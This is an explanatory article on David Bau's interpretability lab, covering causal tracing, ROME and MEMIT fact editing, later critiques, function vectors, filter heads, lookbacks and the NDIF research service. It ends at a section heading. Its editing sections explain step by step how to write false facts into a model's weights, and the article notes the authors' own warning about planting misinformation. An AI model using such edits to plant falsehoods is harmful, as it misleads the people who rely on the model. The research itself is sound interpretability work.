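# David Bau's interpretability lab at Northeastern University and the National Deep Inference Fabric

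## From image networks to editing a fact in GPT, 2015 to 2022

David Bau is a computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston. His lab works on interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training data, but training sets the numbers inside it, and nobody writes down what those numbers do. Bau's group tries to find out by changing something partway through a calculation and measuring the effect on the result. The lab is best known for ROME, a 2022 method that rewrites a fact in a language model by altering one matrix. Causal tracing, a separate method from the same paper, finds where in the network the model retrieves such facts. Bau also directs the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared service for running experiments of this kind on large models.

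Bau came to interpretability from industry. According to his online CV, he has a mathematics degree from Harvard and a master's from Cornell, where he co-wrote the textbook *Numerical Linear Algebra*. ROME, which is essentially a least-squares problem, also relies on linear algebra. After Cornell, he worked for about two decades as a software engineer, first at Microsoft, partly on the engine of Internet Explorer, then at Crossgain and BEA Systems, and from 2004 at Google, where he created Google Talk and led teams on image search. In 2015 he left for a doctorate at MIT under Antonio Torralba, a computer vision researcher. He spent 2021 and 2022 as a postdoctoral fellow with Martin Wattenberg at Harvard, and joined Northeastern as an assistant professor in 2022.

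### Inside a transformer

ROME works on transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT and most other language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two contributions to it:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the vector for one token after layer l. The term a(l) comes from attention heads, which in GPT-style models can move information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The term m(l) comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which transforms the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to calculate a probability for every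 possible next token.

The entries of all these matrices are the model's weights, or parameters. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. An activation is a vector that the network computes at some layer while processing a particular input. In an intervention, researchers overwrite an activation during a run and let the rest of the calculation continue to see how this changes the output.

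### How a layer came to look like a memory

Bau's early research at MIT dealt with images. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) asked whether single units of an image classifier correspond to things a person could name. They collected pictures with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, marked the regions where each unit's activation was highest, and measured the overlap between those regions and each label. Units in early layers tended to match colours and textures, while later layers had more detectors for objects and their parts. They then rotated the 256 axes of one layer at random, which replaces each unit with a mixture of units without losing information, and the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. So the matches reflected something about how that network was organised. But they were only correlations, since a unit can be active wherever there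 is a tree without contributing to the network's answer.

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) took up the causal question with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images. They set chosen units to zero or to a high value and looked at what disappeared or appeared. In a generator of conference rooms, switching off 20 of 512 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which units were chosen. Switching off units for tables and chairs only shrank them. Switching on "door" units in a church scene added a door in a matching style to a building, but never to the sky. They also used the technique to improve images. After they switched off 20 units that produced visual glitches, a standard measure of distance from real photographs fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17.

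These interventions changed activations, one run at a time. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) changed the weights instead. They treated a layer as a linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s. In this view, a matrix W stores pairs of vectors, each made of a key k and a value v, and multiplying W by a key returns roughly the matching value. In an image generator, the key is a vector that recurs at similar places in many pictures, and the value determines the shape drawn there. To make a church generator draw trees in place of domes, W must be changed so that the dome key returns the tree value while the other pairs stay as they are. The edit converted 92% of dome pixels when the replacement was a spire and 49% when it was a tree. A similar edit removed every visible watermark from 1,000 generated images. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction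 rules* (2021), which Bau co-wrote, applied the technique to image classifiers. The 2020 paper had ended by naming GPT-3 among the models whose rules people might want to rewrite next.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau, Alex Andonian and Yonatan Belinkov did this for language models in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They wrote each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Space Needle, its location and Seattle. Before editing a fact, they wanted to know which activations the model depends on when it retrieves it, so they developed causal tracing, which runs the same prompt three ways.

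In the clean run, the experimenters give the model "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record every activation. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer, which removes much of the information about which building the sentence concerns and lowers the probability of "Seattle". In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back the clean run's activation at one token and one layer, then let the calculation continue. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that single activation carried enough information to restore the answer. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer maps where the model retrieves the fact.

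The experiment used GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, and 1,000 facts that the model already completed correctly. In the clean runs, the correct word had an average probability of 27.0%. Adding noise three times as large as the normal spread of the token vectors reduced this to 8.47%. The paper calls this loss the total effect and reports it as 18.6 percentage points. Two places in the map stood out. The first, the last token of the prompt in the final layers, was expected because the output comes directly from there. The second, the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers, was a new finding. Restoring a single activation there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, a little under half of the loss.

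Then they measured the two kinds of contribution at that token separately. Restoring the output of MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the output of attention recovered only 1.6. They restored ten neighbouring layers at a time because, as the appendix reports, restoring one MLP layer's output did almost nothing. "Locating" a fact therefore means finding a band of layers at one position in the sentence rather than a single spot.

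In a further experiment, Meng and colleagues froze the MLP outputs at the subject token in their corrupted state while restoring the activations around them. Activations in higher layers kept their effect, but those in the lowest layers lost theirs, which means that they had worked through the MLPs above them. Freezing attention did not produce this difference between layers. Based on these results, they proposed that a middle MLP layer receives a vector that encodes the subject and returns properties of that subject, that the results add up over several layers, and that attention later copies them to the end of the sentence.

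Some cases differed from the average. For "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi Electric", the decisive token was in the first word. The strength of the noise also mattered, since noise a third as strong barely disturbed the answer and left little to measure. But the same general pattern appeared in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, open models with 6 and 20 billion parameters, and it held when the researchers corrupted an extra token after the subject.

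### Writing a new fact into the matrix

If the proposed mechanism is right, it should be possible to change a fact by changing what one middle MLP layer returns for one subject. Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, does this by editing the second matrix of the MLP at layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, which it treats as the kind of key–value memory Bau had edited in image generators.

Suppose the aim is to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome. ROME first needs a key for the subject. It runs the model on several short texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" and averages the vectors that reach the second matrix at the last token of the name. Next it needs a value. An optimiser searches for a vector which, when it replaces the MLP's output at that token, makes the model continue the sentence with "Rome". The search carries a penalty for changing how the model completes "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower.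 No weights have changed up to this point. The last step is a formula:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, where Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

W is the original matrix and W′ the edited one. The vector k∗ is the key for the subject, and v∗ is the new value. The matrix C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys already in the memory. C describes the directions those keys tend to occupy, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. The raised T turns a column into a row. Λ is the difference between the wanted output, v∗, and the old one, Wk∗, divided by a number that makes the edited matrix return exactly v∗ when given k∗. A column times a row gives a matrix whose rows are all multiples of a single row. Such a matrix has rank one, which is where the method gets its name.

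The formula is the solution to a constrained least-squares problem. If V holds the values that belong to the keys in K, and W already fits those pairs as well as a matrix can, then WC = VKᵀ. Adding the constraint W′k∗ = v∗ leads to W′C = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the update. Of all the matrices that return v∗ for k∗, W′ fits the stored pairs with the smallest total squared error. The keys that GPT-2 XL stored in training are unknown, so the researchers estimated C from 100,000 keys that the model produced while processing Wikipedia. One edit took about two seconds on a single graphics processor.

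A small example shows what the edit does and how it can cause damage. Let W have the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), let C be the identity matrix, and let the key k∗ = (1, 0) get the new value v∗ = (0, 3). The old output for this key is (2, 0), so Λ = (0, 3) − (2, 0) = (−2, 3), and the divisor is 1. The edited matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (3, 1), and it returns (0, 3) for the key (1, 0). The key (0, 1) is at right angles to k∗, so it keeps its old output, (0, 1). But the key (1, 1) overlaps with k∗, so the edit also changes its output from (2, 1) to (0, 4), which was not intended.

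The job of C is to limit such damage. Suppose the memory already holds exactly two keys, (0, 1) and (1, 1). Then C has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the same formula gives a different edit:

| Key | Output before | After, C = identity | After, C from the stored keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (2, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, −0.5) |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 4) | (1, 2.5) |

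The total squared error on the two stored keys falls from 13 to 6.5. No choice of C could bring it to zero while the keys overlap. In a language model, similar subjects probably have overlapping keys, so an edit's side effects are most likely to appear in subjects similar to the edited one.

### The CounterFact test

Meng and colleagues write on a project page that their evaluation aims to distinguish "knowing" from "saying". A model can learn to repeat that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and still give directions to it through Paris. To measure the difference, they built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, each replacing a true fact. Every statement comes with two paraphrases, which test whether the edit generalises, and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the original answer is still correct, which test whether the edit is specific. For example, an edit that moves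 the Eiffel Tower to Rome should not change the model's answer about where the Louvre is.

In 2022 the paper reported the following percentages for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of these records. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other three, so a low value in any of them lowers it.

| Method | Success | Generalisation | Specificity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
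| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |

MEND is an auxiliary network trained to predict the weight changes that make an edit. Every method in the table could plant the false statement. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on the new statement) also spread it to neighbours, and the limited form often failed on paraphrases. Only ROME did well on both neighbours and paraphrases, though its specificity was 2.7 points lower than the unedited model's. On GPT-J, ROME scored 99.9 for planting the statement, 99.1 for paraphrases and 78.9 for specificity.

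The success test is lenient, because it counts an edit as successful when the false object becomes more probable than the true one, whether or not the model would actually produce it. That is why even the unedited model "succeeds" in 22% of cases. The authors therefore looked at generated text as well. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model edited with ROME wrote that he worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine, and it did not change the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan. Other edits worked less well. After the video game Sonic Drift 2 was reassigned to Microsoft, the edited GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Fifteen volunteers compared passages on 50 edited facts and were 1.8 times more likely to choose ROME's text than text from limited fine-tuning as more consistent with the new fact. They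 also found ROME's text somewhat less fluent, which the automatic measures had not detected.

To test whether the edits worked because causal tracing had found the right place, Meng and colleagues tried ROME at many combinations of layer and token. The best results came at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, with generalisation peaking at layer 18. They also tried editing attention weights in the late layers. The resulting model repeated that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but when prompted to describe the tower, it reverted to calling it a symbol of France. These results are decent evidence for the proposed mechanism, at least on average. However, a match between averages does not show that tracing a particular fact finds the best layer for editing it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* took up that question in 2023.

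The authors note that ROME edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is" does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". They did not study logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. They presented the method as a tool for studying how models store facts, and warned that someone could use it to plant misinformation.

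### From one edit to ten thousand

Applying ROME repeatedly does not overcome the first of these limits. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) found that ROME performed well on GPT-J up to 10 edits and began to degrade at 32. Their alternative, MEMIT, builds on the fact that causal tracing had already implicated a range of layers. It spreads each edit across that range, which in GPT-J is the six layers from 3 to 8.

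For each new fact, MEMIT first finds the vector that the subject's last token ought to have after layer 8 for the model to give the new answer. It then edits the layers from the bottom up. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the missing difference, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest, which makes the shares roughly equal. Because every change alters the input to the layers above, the method recomputes the activations before each step. Within a layer it inserts all the facts together:

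Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Δ is the change to the matrix, K₁ holds the new keys, and R holds the differences between the wanted outputs and the current ones. C₀ has the same role as C in ROME, with a weight that sets how much the old memories count relative to the new ones. ROME makes its one new pair fit exactly, while MEMIT minimises the total error over old and new pairs, so thousands of edits can share one matrix without any of them having to fit exactly. This looser fit is a disadvantage when there are few edits, where models edited with ROME were better at giving the new fact when the prompt was rephrased.

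After 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% on success, 88.6% on generalisation and 73.7% on specificity, compared with 83.5% specificity before any edit. The edits took about seven and a half hours. ROME scored 50.2%, 50.4% and 50.2%, which is about chance because each test compares two probabilities, and the text its edited model produced was almost unrelated to the subjects. Fine-tuning reached 99.4% on success, but the model's output degenerated into repetition. In GPT-NeoX, MEMIT scored 97.2%, 82.2% and 70.8% on the three measures.

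Some relations, such as the sport an athlete plays, were hard to edit with every method, and MEMIT, like ROME, edited facts in only one direction. These results also come from inserting all the facts at once, whereas a user keeping a model up to date would edit it repeatedly. When *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used MEMIT to edit GPT-J one fact at a time, the model's accuracy on neighbouring facts declined steadily, as it did with ROME.

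## What the lab and its students found next, 2023 to 2026

Causal tracing had identified the same layers where ROME's edits worked best, but only on average. If tracing finds where a model stores a particular fact, an edit to that fact should work best at the layer where tracing shows the strongest effect for that fact.

Peter Hase, then a student researcher at Google, and three colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and measured the tracing effect at each layer, meaning the share of the lost probability that returned when they restored the MLP outputs around that layer. Then they used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine of the model's 28 layers, one at a time, and scored each edit by how close it brought the false answer's probability to 1. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13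 at layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, and near zero at most other layers. ROME could change many facts even though their strongest traces were outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, some as late as layers 16 to 20.

The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so much of the variation probably came from that one layer, leaving little for tracing to explain. But the result also held in GPT-2 XL, for other measures of success such as performance on paraphrases, and when the team erased or strengthened facts instead of replacing them. Across all these variants and four editing methods, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation.

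Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds up information about a subject over many layers, so a strong edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. In their view, tracing shows where a model carries a fact during a run, not where best to intervene. They accept that tracing helped reveal the role of MLP layers at the subject's last token, and they note that ROME works better on average at that token than at others. That part of the localization claim holds, but the trace of a single fact does not identify the best layer for editing it.

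Meng and Bau discussed the methods and conclusions with Hase's team, which thanks them in the paper. Bau's lab still relies on the 2022 account of how models recall facts. For example, *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) cites it for the step in which a model fills in what it knows about each item in a list.

### Facts that follow from an edit

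Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, examined whether editing one fact in a model also changes the facts that depend on it. For example, if Lionel Messi changes teams, the league he plays in may change too. They built a test of 5,000 edits with questions about such consequences, tried three editing methods on five models, and found that the edited models often missed them. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better.

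He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, measured the problem for ROME in GPT-J. To say which country the world's tallest building is in, a model must get from "tallest building" to the Burj Khalifa, and from there to the United Arab Emirates. The researchers edited either the first or the second of these facts, at layer 5:

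| Fact edited | New fact recalled when rephrased | Two-step question correct |
|---|---|---|
| First step (240 cases) | 92.5% | 28.3% |
| Second step (359 cases) | 79.7% | 3.9% |

Their explanation is that models tend to work out the first step in early layers and the second in later ones. If a new location for the Burj Khalifa is written into layer 5, the model may reach it before working out which building the question is about. When He and colleagues moved the edit to layer 20, accuracy rose to 10.0% for second-step edits but fell to 3.3% for first-step edits. So the choice of layer seems to affect whether a model uses a new fact, though it hardly affects whether the model can repeat it. Writing the same edit into six layers at once brought average two-step accuracy to 31.6%, but specificity on CounterFact fell from 76.3% to 17.0%.

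The prompts in this experiment discouraged the model from writing out the intermediate step. *MQuAKE* (2023), the source of the questions, had reported that edited models do substantially better when they reason in writing. The model can recall the new fact but has trouble combining it with other facts internally.

### Editing in realistic use

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used editing to correct a model's wrong answers. Earlier tests usually gave the model each correct word of the answer before asking for the next, and cut off the output at the length of the right answer. Yang's team let the model write until it stopped by itself, and had another language model judge the result. On questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had got wrong, six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% under the usual scoring.

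The percentages for ROME and MEMIT were:

| Model | Method | One edit, usual scoring | One edit, free answer | After 1,000 edits in sequence, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 | 0.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 | 0.2 |
| Mistral-7b | ROME | 84.5 | 55.5 | 0.1 |
| Mistral-7b | MEMIT | 85.0 | 56.3 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3-8b | ROME | 98.7 | 69.1 | 0.1 |
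| Llama-3-8b | MEMIT | 96.7 | 64.9 | 0.0 |

Much of the drop for single edits came from what the model wrote after the right answer. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model answered Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen and then kept repeating the name. After 1,000 edits, the models also got wrong nearly all the unrelated questions they had previously answered correctly.

A known fault in ROME's original code does not explain these results, because Yang and colleagues used a corrected version, R-ROME. The original code computed its keys inconsistently, and models edited with it collapsed within 100 sequential edits, according to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025). Models edited with R-ROME went through 5,000 edits without a sudden collapse, though their general abilities still declined slowly.

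The evidence on MEMIT is more mixed. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-J lost every edit within 25 sequential uses of ROME but kept them all at the recorded checkpoints with MEMIT. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) used MEMIT to make 1,000 sequential edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 62.75% to 60.5%. Yet in three of the five combinations of model and method that Anand ran, the MMLU score dropped to chance while the measured success of the edits stayed at 100%, so a high success score does not rule out severe damage to the model.

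A simple alternative to editing a model is to store new facts as text, retrieve the relevant ones and add them to the prompt. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) compared a system of this kind with nine ways of changing a model's parameters. In an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, ROME succeeded on 36% of single edits and 1% of sequential ones, while retrieval succeeded on 85% and 90%. AlphaEdit, a newer method from the same family as ROME, succeeded on 46% of sequential edits but correctly answered only 7.6% of questions about facts the edits implied. However, retrieval makes each answer slower, and Ren and colleagues do not reject parameter editing altogether.

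ROME still works as an experimental tool for changing one fact and then asking the model about it directly. Even under Yang's stricter scoring, it scored between 83.6% and 87.7% for single edits on CounterFact. It does much worse than retrieval at keeping a model up to date.

### The lab in 2026

Kevin Meng, ROME's first author, was an undergraduate when he worked on it with Bau. Most of the lab's later language-model research has focused less on facts than on operations, such as how a model carries a task, searches a list or keeps track of who did what. Doctoral students led much of this work, including Eric Todd on function vectors, Arnab Sen Sharma on filter heads and Nikhil Prakash on lookbacks, all explained below. Sheridan Feucht studies how models copy text, and Rohit Gandikota studies how to remove concepts from them. Koyena Pal led *Future Lens* (2023), which found that a single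 activation can reveal the token two places ahead more than 48% of the time. David Atkinson led a 2026 paper on introspection in language models, and Kevin Lu led one on protein-folding networks.

Bau's CV, as of November 2026, also lists Alex Loftus, Andy Arditi and Grace Proebsting as doctoral students. The postdocs are Natalie Shapira, Gabriele Sarti, Benno Krojer and Sheng-Yu Wang, who started in October 2026. Among former postdocs, Aaron Mueller is now a professor at Boston University, and Samuel Marks and Chris Wendler are research scientists at Anthropic and WorldLabs, respectively.

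### Function vectors

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", it will probably answer "slow" without being told to give opposites. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model that carry information about which task to perform.

They began by recording the output of every attention head at the last token of many prompts for the same task, and averaging it for each head. Next they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated any task. They ran the model on the shuffled prompt, replaced one head's output with its average from the good prompts, and measured the difference:

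effect of a head = P(right answer, head replaced) − P(right answer, shuffled prompt alone)

The method uses the same logic as causal tracing, but with shuffled examples instead of noise. Averaged over many tasks, the effect was strongest in a small group of attention heads, mostly in the early-middle layers. For GPT-J, which has 448 heads, the team took the top ten and added up their average outputs for a given task. They call this sum a function vector.

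To test it, they gave GPT-J a single word with no examples and added the vector to the layer 9 activation at the last token. Across six tasks, including antonyms, plurals and translation into French, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding the average activation of an entire layer, rather than of selected heads, reached only 9.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a function vector raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. On 34 other tasks, accuracy with the vector was 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2. The researchers counted only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples, so these figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores.

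The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Adding the antonym vector raised the rate at which GPT-J completed "The word 'x' means" with the opposite of the word from 1.5% to 55.2%. The effect fell sharply when Todd and colleagues added vectors at late layers, which suggests that a function vector triggers calculations in the layers that follow rather than containing the answer itself.

Later research has mostly supported the finding. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that function vectors behaved much like another kind of task representation, but attempts to use them to trigger tasks without examples failed in Google's Gemma 3 models. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) offers a way to find the heads with less computation, using one run per prompt and no search over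 interventions. Todd has since studied prompts in which every token is a variable with no fixed meaning. In *In-Context Algebra* (2026), he and his co-authors found that models trained on such prompts develop symbolic strategies for working out what the tokens stand for.

### Filter heads

A function vector represents a whole task. Sen Sharma's team asked whether a model can also represent a condition, such as "is a fruit", separately from the list it applies to. The answer depends on how an attention head selects the tokens it reads from. The head computes a query vector at the current token and a key vector at every earlier token, then reads mostly from the tokens whose keys best match the query.

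The researchers gave Llama-70B one prompt asking for the fruit in a list and another asking for the vehicle in a different list, which also contained a fruit. They copied the queries of selected attention heads at the end of the first prompt into the same place in the second. If those queries hold the condition "is a fruit", the model should now choose the fruit from the second list. Changing one head often had too little effect because other heads counteracted the change, so the team trained a selection procedure to find a group of heads that works together, and it selected 79, fewer than 2% of the total.

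With these heads' queries in place, the model picked the fruit, or whatever else the first prompt had asked for, in 86.3% of cases. The same heads transferred conditions about people's professions almost as well (83.6%) and about nationalities less well (50.4%), but failed on rhymes (4.1%). They also worked across languages and list formats. When the first list contained no item that met the condition, the transfer still succeeded in about 80% of cases, so the queries did not simply contain an answer. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" together made the model pick a fruit or a vehicle in 65% of cases.

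Sen Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the model needs these heads by stopping them from reading the list. Accuracy fell from 100% to 22.5%, but stayed at 99.6% when the team did the same to 79 random heads. For counting the matching items, accuracy fell only to 89.8% after the team disabled the heads it had found for that task, so the model must count at least partly by other means. The heads that carry function vectors scored 0.2% on the transfer test, which indicates that they play a different role.

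Transferring the queries has almost no effect, however, if the question comes before the list. The model can then check each item as it reads it and mark the match in that item's activations. To confirm this, the researchers planted the mark on a wrong item, and the model chose that item. The two strategies correspond to what programmers call lazy evaluation, which does a calculation only when something needs the result, and eager evaluation, which does it in advance.

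### Lookbacks

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) tested models on short stories, written to a fixed pattern, in which characters know different things. For example, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains, or answer "unknown" if she could not know. The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and the team repeated them on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and, through NDIF, on a 405-billion-parameter Llama model.

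The researchers hypothesize that the model marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. It attaches the marks for Carla and the cup to the word "coffee". When the question mentions Carla and the cup, attention uses those marks to find the right place in the story and retrieves another mark, "second drink". A further step uses this mark to retrieve the word itself. The researchers call each of these steps a lookback. It resembles a pointer in a computer program, which holds the address of a piece of data instead of the data.

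The most telling experiment used a second story, in which Carla and her cup come first and the cup contains tea. The team copied the activation at the last token of this story's prompt into the run on the original story, one layer at a time. When they copied it from layers after 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea", because by then the activation contained the word. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the answer became "beer", which is wrong for both prompts. The pointer hypothesis predicts this, because the activation would point to the first drink, which is beer in the original story. The model must therefore replace the pointer with the word between layers 52 and 56.

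Other stories state that one character can see what the other does. In these stories, the relevant information appears in the sentence about visibility up to layer 23, and in the question and answer tokens after layer 31. Between those layers, replacing the activations at either place alone had no effect, but replacing them at both did. This is consistent with a third lookback that connects the two places. Because the stories had only two characters, the experiments could not show exactly what information this lookback retrieves.

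These experiments are careful, but their material is narrow. Each used 80 story pairs that the model answered correctly, although an appendix extends the analysis to an existing set of more varied stories. The model could also use the first two lookbacks to answer a plain question about who poured what, so the evidence that it tracks beliefs in particular rests mostly on the visibility stories. Prakash and colleagues warn against reading the results as evidence of humanlike thought.

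### Copying, erasure and agents

Feucht studies induction heads, which let a model continue a passage by copying from earlier in the text. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy token by token from heads that copy the meanings of whole words. Bau compares this to copying a sentence onto paper either letter by letter or word by word. The two kinds of heads work together on ordinary text, and those that copy meanings also contribute to translation.

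Gandikota's work on erasure began with image generators and partly builds on ROME. In 2023 he and his colleagues removed concepts such as an artist's style by training a model to reverse its own behaviour whenever a prompt called for them. A method published in 2024 generalised the formulas behind ROME and MEMIT so one calculation could change many concepts in an image generator while preserving others. He then turned to language models with Feucht, Marks and Bau in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

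The lab has also begun to study AI agents, systems that produce text and also act through software tools. *Agents of Chaos*, a research report from February 2026, lists Shapira first among its 38 authors, who include Bau, five of his doctoral students and researchers from outside the lab.

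## Building a shared service for looking inside large models, 2023 to 2026

Causal tracing, function vectors and lookbacks all depend on reading or changing activations while a model runs. Outsiders cannot do this with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because these services return only the model's output. Open-weight models allow it, but the largest ones are too big for most university labs to run.

The main obstacle is memory. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. Models commonly store each weight in two bytes, so the weights alone take up 810 gigabytes (GB). A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes (TB). Labs run such models on graphics processing units (GPUs). An Nvidia H200 GPU has 141 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them, called a node, holds about 1.1 TB. The Llama model fits on one node and leaves some 320 GB for activations. The trillion-weight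 model needs at least two nodes and software to divide the work between them.

In *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues looked at 184 papers on the internals of open models. In 2019 and 2020, the median newly released open model was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied at the time, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. More capable open models had become available, yet 60.6% of the papers since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on the MMLU exam, where guessing gives about 25%. Researchers may have chosen small models because they are easier to analyse, as well as because they cost less.

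### The grant and the partners

Work on a shared service began before the federal money arrived. The server's code repository dates from July 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms' *National Deep Inference Fabric*. In May 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern to build the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). "Inference" here means running a trained model.

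Bau is the lead investigator, and his Northeastern colleagues Jonathan Bell, Carla Brodley, Arjun Guha and Byron Wallace are co-investigators. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois provides the computers. The Public Interest Technology University Network (PIT-UN), a consortium of 63 universities and colleges, helps bring in researchers from other fields. In Northeastern's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to 'democratize' artificial intelligence*, Bau compared the service to an MRI scanner that can read "every single neuron at every single moment".

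The award runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028, and NSF commits the money in stages. According to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a copy of the federal award record, the total committed rose from $1.6 million at the start to $6.2 million by August 2025, about 69% of the announced grant. The record showed no cut or renewal at that point. NDIF lists a small staff, with Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman as principal software engineer, two research software engineers and an outreach manager.

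### From a few lines of code to a shared model

Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, an open-source Python library that extends PyTorch, which most of them already use to build neural networks. The code goes inside a block that begins with `model.trace(...)`. By default the experiment runs on the researcher's own computer, but adding `remote=True` sends it to NDIF.

For remote work, NNsight first downloads a skeleton of the model from Hugging Face, the website where developers publish open models. The skeleton contains the shape of every matrix but none of the weights, so it fits on a laptop. This step also controls access, because a researcher without the developer's permission to download a restricted model cannot get its skeleton either.

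In the system that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, NNsight then turned the experiment into what they call an intervention graph. They start by describing the model's own run as a graph C = (V, A, E). V contains the values that the model computes and A contains the operations that compute them. E contains arrows, each leading from a value to an operation that uses it, or from an operation to its result. The researcher's experiment is a second graph of the same kind, C′ = (V′, A′, E′), and two sets of arrows connect it to the first:

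getters G ⊆ V × A′, setters S ⊆ V′ × A

A getter passes a value from the model to an operation in the experiment, and a setter passes a result from the experiment back into the model.

For example, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B two prompts at once, "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and the same sentence about the Louvre. They copied the layer 5 activation at the last token of "Colosseum" over the one at the last token of "Louvre", and the model's answer for the Louvre changed from Paris to Rome. The getter retrieves the layer 5 output before the copy, and the setter passes the altered output to the next layer afterward.

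The combined graph must not contain a loop. An experiment cannot take a value from layer 20 and use it to change layer 5 in the same run, because layer 20 depends on layer 5. The researcher would need two runs for that.

After building the graph, NNsight writes it to a text file and sends it to NDIF, which places it in a queue for the chosen model. A very large model is spread over many GPUs, each holding a slice of the weights. One GPU receives the graph and passes it to the others. When the run reaches a point where the experiment reads or changes something, the system assembles the slices of the activation into a complete vector, carries out the researcher's operation, and divides the result again. At the end, NDIF stores the values the researcher marked with `.save()` and notifies the researcher's computer, which downloads them. All other activations stay on the cluster.

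### Sharing one loaded model

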